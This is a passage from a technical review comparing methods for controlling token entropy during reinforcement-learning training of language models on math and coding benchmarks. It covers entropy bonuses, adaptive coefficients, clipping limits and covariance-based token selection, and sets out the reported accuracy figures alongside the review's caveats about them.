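| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 72.4% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 57.9% | 53.2% | 58.1% |

The restricted bonus scored highest in every row, but it beat no bonus by at most about 3 points. AEnt and SIREN also control the level of entropy, so their gains can't be attributed to the choice of tokens alone.

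Hu and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of the tail. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the tail from the same bonus recovered the loss. This is the most direct evidence that the tail causes the harm, though it comes from a test with only 30 problems. The paper says it averaged eight attempts per problem, but two of the scores, 53.23% and 58.13%, can't result from that procedure, so those runs probably used a different number of attempts.

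### Why restriction alone does not make a coefficient safe

Jiang and colleagues removed the entropy target from SIREN and kept both restrictions. Entropy then rose far too high even at α = 0.0001, and average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 30.6%. An ordinary entropy bonus ten times as large had not caused such a rise on the same model. Using the target without the restrictions gave 43.6%, so the full method's gain depended on combining the target with the restrictions.

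SIREN's averaging may explain the surprisingly low threshold. It divides the entropy by the number of selected positions, not by the length of the response, so each selected position receives a larger push. Restricting the entropy to a set of likely tokens also has less effect as the policy becomes less certain, because the set grows. In a nearly uniform distribution, the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability contains almost the whole vocabulary, so the restriction excludes very few tokens when it is most needed.

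Shen saw a similar failure when AEnt used a constant coefficient. Entropy rose sharply partway through training, and responses grew longer as the model repeated its reasoning, but test scores were about the same as with an adjustable coefficient.

Hu and colleagues propose a different way to keep responses varied. Their method, Info-GRPO, adds a random number from a small set to the prompt for half the responses to each training problem. It rewards low entropy on those prompts and, with half the weight, high entropy on the original prompts. The model can then use different approaches for different numbers while staying confident about each token within an approach.

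DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 66.0% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with the method Hu and colleagues tested, compared with 62.5% with GRPO. Token-level entropy fell faster than under GRPO, so the gain did not come from keeping it high. When the two entropy terms had equal weight, training became unstable and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 62.1% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues did not test the method with the same number in every prompt, so how much varying the number contributed is unknown.

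### Does training ignore the bonus?

When the coefficient is small, the reward can outweigh the bonus so much that the entropy curve looks the same as it would without the bonus. This was roughly the case at 0.0001 for He and colleagues and at 0.001 for Jiang and colleagues. Somewhat larger coefficients did affect training, and destroyed the same models. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, even 0.0001 had an effect, improving accuracy on short responses.

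Several runs benefited from a fixed bonus. In early experiments, He and colleagues found that α = 0.005 kept entropy higher than 0.001 did and gave higher test scores. In their later sweep, the same value made the model fail. A value that works in one setup may therefore fail in another.

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, report the largest gain. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a limit of 2,048 tokens and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Their table averages results over sets of 8, 16 and 32 attempts.

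| | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8% | 57.6% |
| GRPO | 34.9% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 40.8% | 65.3% |

The entropy bonus raised accuracy 5.9 points above GRPO's, but about half of that gain only recovered accuracy that GRPO had lost. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the bonus raised average accuracy from 38.7% to 39.6%. Cao and colleagues also describe an entropy explosion with the bonus, so high entropy does not always ruin a model by the time it is tested.

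Shen found smaller gains in accuracy but faster learning. Training with the ordinary bonus reached GRPO's best score after 49 GPU-hours instead of 57 in one setting, and after 215 instead of 237 in another. In the first setting, which used α = 0.002, entropy was stable at first but began to swing widely after about 175 steps, when the test score stopped improving.

Reporting only the best checkpoint can hide such late failures. Shen reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks, as did Jiang and colleagues, so a run could become unstable afterwards without lowering its published score. Choosing checkpoints on the test set also inflates all the scores somewhat, especially those that fluctuate most.

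An intermediate fixed coefficient therefore seems to keep entropy stable in some runs of limited length. It is less clear whether it can do so indefinitely. In He and colleagues' sweep, entropy in the 0.0005 run exploded only eventually, and the run might have looked stable if they had stopped it early. A convincing test would try several values between 0.0001 and 0.0005, repeat each run, and continue well beyond the point where the test score levels off.

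## Other ways to hold entropy, and whether holding it helps

Several methods prevent entropy collapse more reliably than a fixed bonus does. Some adjust the bonus during training, and others change which token updates the optimiser uses. Their effect on single-attempt accuracy varies across studies, but they more often raise the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts.

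### Adjusting the coefficient during training

He and colleagues replaced the fixed entropy coefficient with a target for entropy itself. For each batch $k$, the software measures the entropy $e_k$ of the sampled responses, compares it with a target of 0.2 nats, and moves a running value $c$ up or down by 0.005:

$$c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+0.005 & \text{if } e_k<0.2\\ c_k-0.005 & \text{if } e_k>0.2\end{cases}\qquad\quad \alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k & \text{if } e_k\le 0.2\\ 0 & \text{if } e_k>0.2\end{cases}$$

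The value of $c$ starts at zero. The entropies in this example are invented.

| Batch | Entropy (nats) | $c$ | Coefficient α used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The example assumes that $c$ stops at zero, because He and colleagues require a nonnegative coefficient. Without that floor, $c$ would turn negative if entropy stayed above the target for long, and the bonus would still be pushing entropy down when it first fell below 0.2.

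Even the smallest non-zero coefficient in the adaptive version, 0.005, made the model fail when He and colleagues kept it fixed. It can work in the adaptive version because the bonus switches off once entropy passes the target. A fixed coefficient sets how strongly the bonus pushes entropy up, but the resulting entropy also depends on how strongly the reward pushes it down, which changes with the data and the stage of training. The adaptive controller measures entropy and corrects it, much as Ziegler and colleagues' controller did for KL divergence.

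With this rule, the entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B generally stayed above 0.2 nats throughout its training stages, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily. That model took two gradient steps per batch. With four steps, the rule still prevented collapse and improved test scores, but entropy became unstable, so He and colleagues advise against using the rule with many steps per batch. They suspect that the bonus raises the probability of unsuitable tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary. Delay in updating the coefficient may also contribute, since all four steps use a value based on one entropy measurement.

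The controller also uses only the average entropy across positions, so it can't distinguish useful variety from noise. Suppose one model has 1 nat of entropy at the 20% of positions where there is a real choice, and another produces near-random noise, with 10 nats of entropy, at 2% of positions. If entropy is near zero elsewhere, both average 0.2 nats.

### Moving the clipping limits

*DAPO* keeps entropy up without a bonus by raising the upper clipping limit. The usual limit holds a token with a probability of 0.01 to about 0.012, but it never restrains one with a probability of 0.9, because the limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. *DAPO* raises the upper ε to 0.28, which lets the rare token reach 0.0128. The difference compounds over batches, so if the token rose exactly to its limit each time, it would need 22 batches to get from 1% to 50% under the usual limit and 16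 under the new one.

*DAPO* leaves the lower ε at 0.2, because a looser lower limit would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. Adding the higher upper limit to a partly improved version of GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%, a gain of about half a problem out of 30.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. They attribute this to the fact that one token usually has most of the probability. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. Clipping therefore acts mostly on the rare alternatives. When a rare token appears in a correct response, training raises its probability, which spreads the distribution out, and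 the upper limit cuts that rise short. When it appears in a wrong response, training lowers its probability, which concentrates the distribution further, and the lower limit cuts that fall short.

Park and colleagues trained models on random rewards to separate this effect from that of learning. A stricter lower limit raised entropy, and a stricter upper limit lowered it. With both limits at 0.2, the upper one had the larger effect, so entropy fell even though the rewards contained no information. Entropy did not fall this way in a newly initialised model, whose probabilities are close to uniform.

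The proof behind these results covers a single simplified update, so Park and colleagues also tested a real optimiser with real rewards. They copied a model partway through training and took the same next step with different clipping limits switched on. Compared with no clipping, the lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005 nats and the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.0016 nats.

A clipping limit is also a fixed setting, and it can fail in the same way as a fixed bonus. With four gradient steps per batch, He and colleagues found that upper limits of 0.25 and 0.265 slowed the fall in entropy and improved test scores, while *DAPO*'s 0.28 made entropy rise sharply and didn't improve scores. Clipping limits have no effect in on-policy training.

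### Acting on a few tokens

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that interfere with only a tiny share of tokens. Both build on the finding that entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages, and that a few tokens account for most of the effect. For each sampled token $y_i$ with advantage $A_i$, the software computes

$$C_i=\big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\overline{A}\big)$$

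where the bars denote averages over the batch. Clip-Cov picks a few tokens at random from those whose $C_i$ lies between two bounds and leaves them out of the gradient. KL-Cov ranks all tokens by $C_i$ and applies a KL penalty to those at the top, measured from the policy that sampled the batch. Cao and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 for this penalty, a thousand times the value common in reasoning runs, but it affects few tokens and its reference changes with every batch.

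*What Broke & Why* used Clip-Cov with bounds of 1 and 5 and a share of 0.0002, or 200 tokens in a batch of a million. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and two of eight responses are correct. A token with a probability of 99% in a correct response then has a $C_i$ of 0.29 × 1.73 = 0.50, below the lower bound. A token with a probability of 0.1% in a wrong response has a $C_i$ of (−6.6) × (−0.58), or about 3.8, within the bounds. In this example, only rare tokens in wrong responses qualify, so Clip-Cov, much like the lower clipping limit, stops training from eliminating unusual tokens just because they appeared in a failed attempt.

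In that project, entropy settled into a slow decline from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats after several other methods had failed to control it. But when Hao and colleagues switched ordinary clipping almost entirely off, Clip-Cov could not hold entropy steady. They attribute this to factors the method leaves out, including the entropy at each token's own position.

Their alternative, STEER, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy and shrinks the updates with the largest effect in either direction, to no less than 70% of their normal size. This limits how fast entropy changes but sets no target level. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.6% with STEER, 45.7% with Clip-Cov and 44.2% with GRPO. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, STEER again scored highest, at 45.2%, but Clip-Cov scored lower than GRPO, at 41.2% against 42.9%.

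### A direct comparison on one model

Jin and colleagues compared most of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added their own, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which multiplies the updates for tokens with positive advantages by a weight λ between 0 and 1. These updates lowered entropy in their experiments, so λ can be used to control it. In the version guided by entropy, λ starts at zero, rises by 0.05 whenever entropy is at or above 0.2 nats, and falls by 0.05 whenever it is below. Like the adaptive bonus, this version targets a level of entropy, but it adds no term that rewards entropy.

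The comparison also included a control that drops a few randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages, and a method called Entropy-Adv that gives larger advantages to tokens at uncertain positions. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-Adv | 0.017 | 45.5% | 70.9% |
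| GRPO, four steps per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Random removal of positive tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| GRPO, one step per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Reweighting guided by entropy | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.0% | 72.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.7% |
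| Upper clipping value of 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |

Accuracy has no clear relation to entropy. The two most accurate models ended with entropies of 0.187 and 0.017 nats, and accuracy varies by less than three points across all the models. Jin and colleagues don't estimate how much results would vary between repeated runs, so many of the differences could be noise.

The last column does depend on entropy. The two models with the lowest entropy solved the fewest problems in 64 attempts, but above about 0.1 nats, more entropy brought no consistent gain.

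Random removal matched Clip-Cov's accuracy, which suggests that choosing tokens by covariance matters little for a single attempt. But Clip-Cov kept far more entropy and solved more problems in 64 attempts.

The results were different for programming, which was not part of the training. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO with four steps per batch averaged 12.4%, compared with 7.9% for Clip-Cov, 6.9% for reweighting guided by entropy and 5.9% for the higher clipping limit. Clip-Cov, which had higher entropy than GRPO, solved as many problems at least once in 64 attempts (34.6%), but did so less reliably.

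### When the ranking changes

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested whether entropy predicts accuracy across six training methods. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters once with each method, using the same 8,000 problems. They tested the models mainly with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

Entropy did not predict which method would do best. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. The ranking also changed with model size. Clip-Cov had the best average of the six methods on the smaller model and the worst on the larger one, while KL-Cov went from fifth to first.

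The table lists these averages with those from other studies. Cui and colleagues published their figures for a 32-billion-parameter model in *Recipe*, part of the documentation for verl, an open-source training library. The studies use different benchmarks, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Study | Model | GRPO | Higher upper limit | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 52.2% |
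| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2% | 44.7% | 45.7% | 44.4% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 45.0% | 43.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 27.7% | 23.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 33.4% | 28.6% | 35.7% |

For Yu and colleagues, the "higher upper limit" column gives results for the full DAPO method, which makes other changes as well.

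Some of the reshuffling is probably due to chance. With greedy decoding, a single AIME problem moves the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points. The largest gains come from Cui and colleagues, who tested their own methods on the largest model. These gains may reflect the model's size, but no other study in the table used a model that large.

The 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run's accuracy on MATH500 later fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. The paper's results table gives 72.8% accuracy at step 3,600 and doesn't explain the difference.

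Yu and colleagues suggest that the failure sustained itself. With nearly every response wrong, most groups contained no correct one, so the reward gave most updates no signal for recovery. Clip-Cov couldn't supply one, because it only removes updates. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model would still have pushed the policy towards that model in such groups, but no one has tested whether this would have rescued the run. A single failure also can't show how often Clip-Cov fails, and the runs in *What Broke & Why* and in Jin and colleagues' comparison stayed stable.

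### Which entropy training removes

Yu and colleagues argue that the usual measure of entropy mixes changes that help with changes that harm. If $p$ is the pass rate, the average entropy per token on a prompt is

$$H=p\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose token entropy averages 0.2 nats in correct responses and 0.4 in wrong ones. Raising the pass rate from 25% to 75% lowers the overall average from 0.35 to 0.25 nats, although the correct responses are as varied as before. A controller with a target of 0.3 would respond to this improvement by raising entropy.

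The assumption behind this example seems realistic. When Yu and colleagues compared correct and wrong responses to the same questions, the wrong ones had higher entropy in all 12 trained models, and the difference was statistically clear in ten.

To find out whether training removed useful variety, they grouped correct solutions by main strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which is $e$ raised to the entropy of the strategies' shares. Two equally common strategies count as 2. If one grows to 90% of solutions, the number falls to 1.38, or 69% of its starting value. The trained models kept more than that, between 84% and almost 100%.

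Models that kept more strategies also tended to solve more MATH500 problems at least once in 64 attempts. The rank correlation was 0.81 across six small models and 1.00 across five larger ones, though the link is tentative with so few models. It also doesn't hold for single attempts. Among the larger models, the DAPO model kept fewer strategies than the GRPO model but scored higher on MATH500 with one attempt, 77.2% to 71.8%.

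### One attempt or many

The case for holding entropy is strongest when a model gets many attempts. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each of several clipping settings. Removing the upper limit, which raised entropy, increased the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%. The standard deviation between runs was about 2.7 points. Average accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Across 15 clipping settings on a smaller model, entropy closely tracked the share of problems solved at least once but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

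GTPO's results show the harm of losing entropy. Its accuracy was ordinary, but at both sizes its models solved the fewest MATH500 problems within 64 attempts, 85.6% and 89.6%, compared with 92.8% and 94.8% before training.

There is weaker evidence that holding entropy also helps on single attempts. Average accuracy was higher when He and colleagues prevented collapse in long runs on a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Holding entropy may also help when data is scarce. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, found that entropy fell further when they trained on 32 problems instead of 1,000. They added 384 general-knowledge questions and rewarded responses whose pattern of entropy resembled the pattern on those questions. A 4-billion-parameter model's programming score rose from 47.4% to 53.4%, above the 51.0% it reached with 1,000 programming problems.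 Adding the general questions without the extra reward gave 49.5%, so part of the gain came from the data. In medicine, the full method raised the score by less than two points, leaving it well below the score from training on 1,000 problems.

Holding entropy does not necessarily let a model solve new problems, even with many attempts. The best of Yu and colleagues' larger models solved only as many MATH500 problems in 64 attempts as the untrained model. On Jin and colleagues' benchmarks, which were mostly harder, the share of problems solved with many attempts did rise, from 68.4% before training to 75.8% with Clip-Cov, but on-policy GRPO achieved most of that gain without a method to hold entropy.
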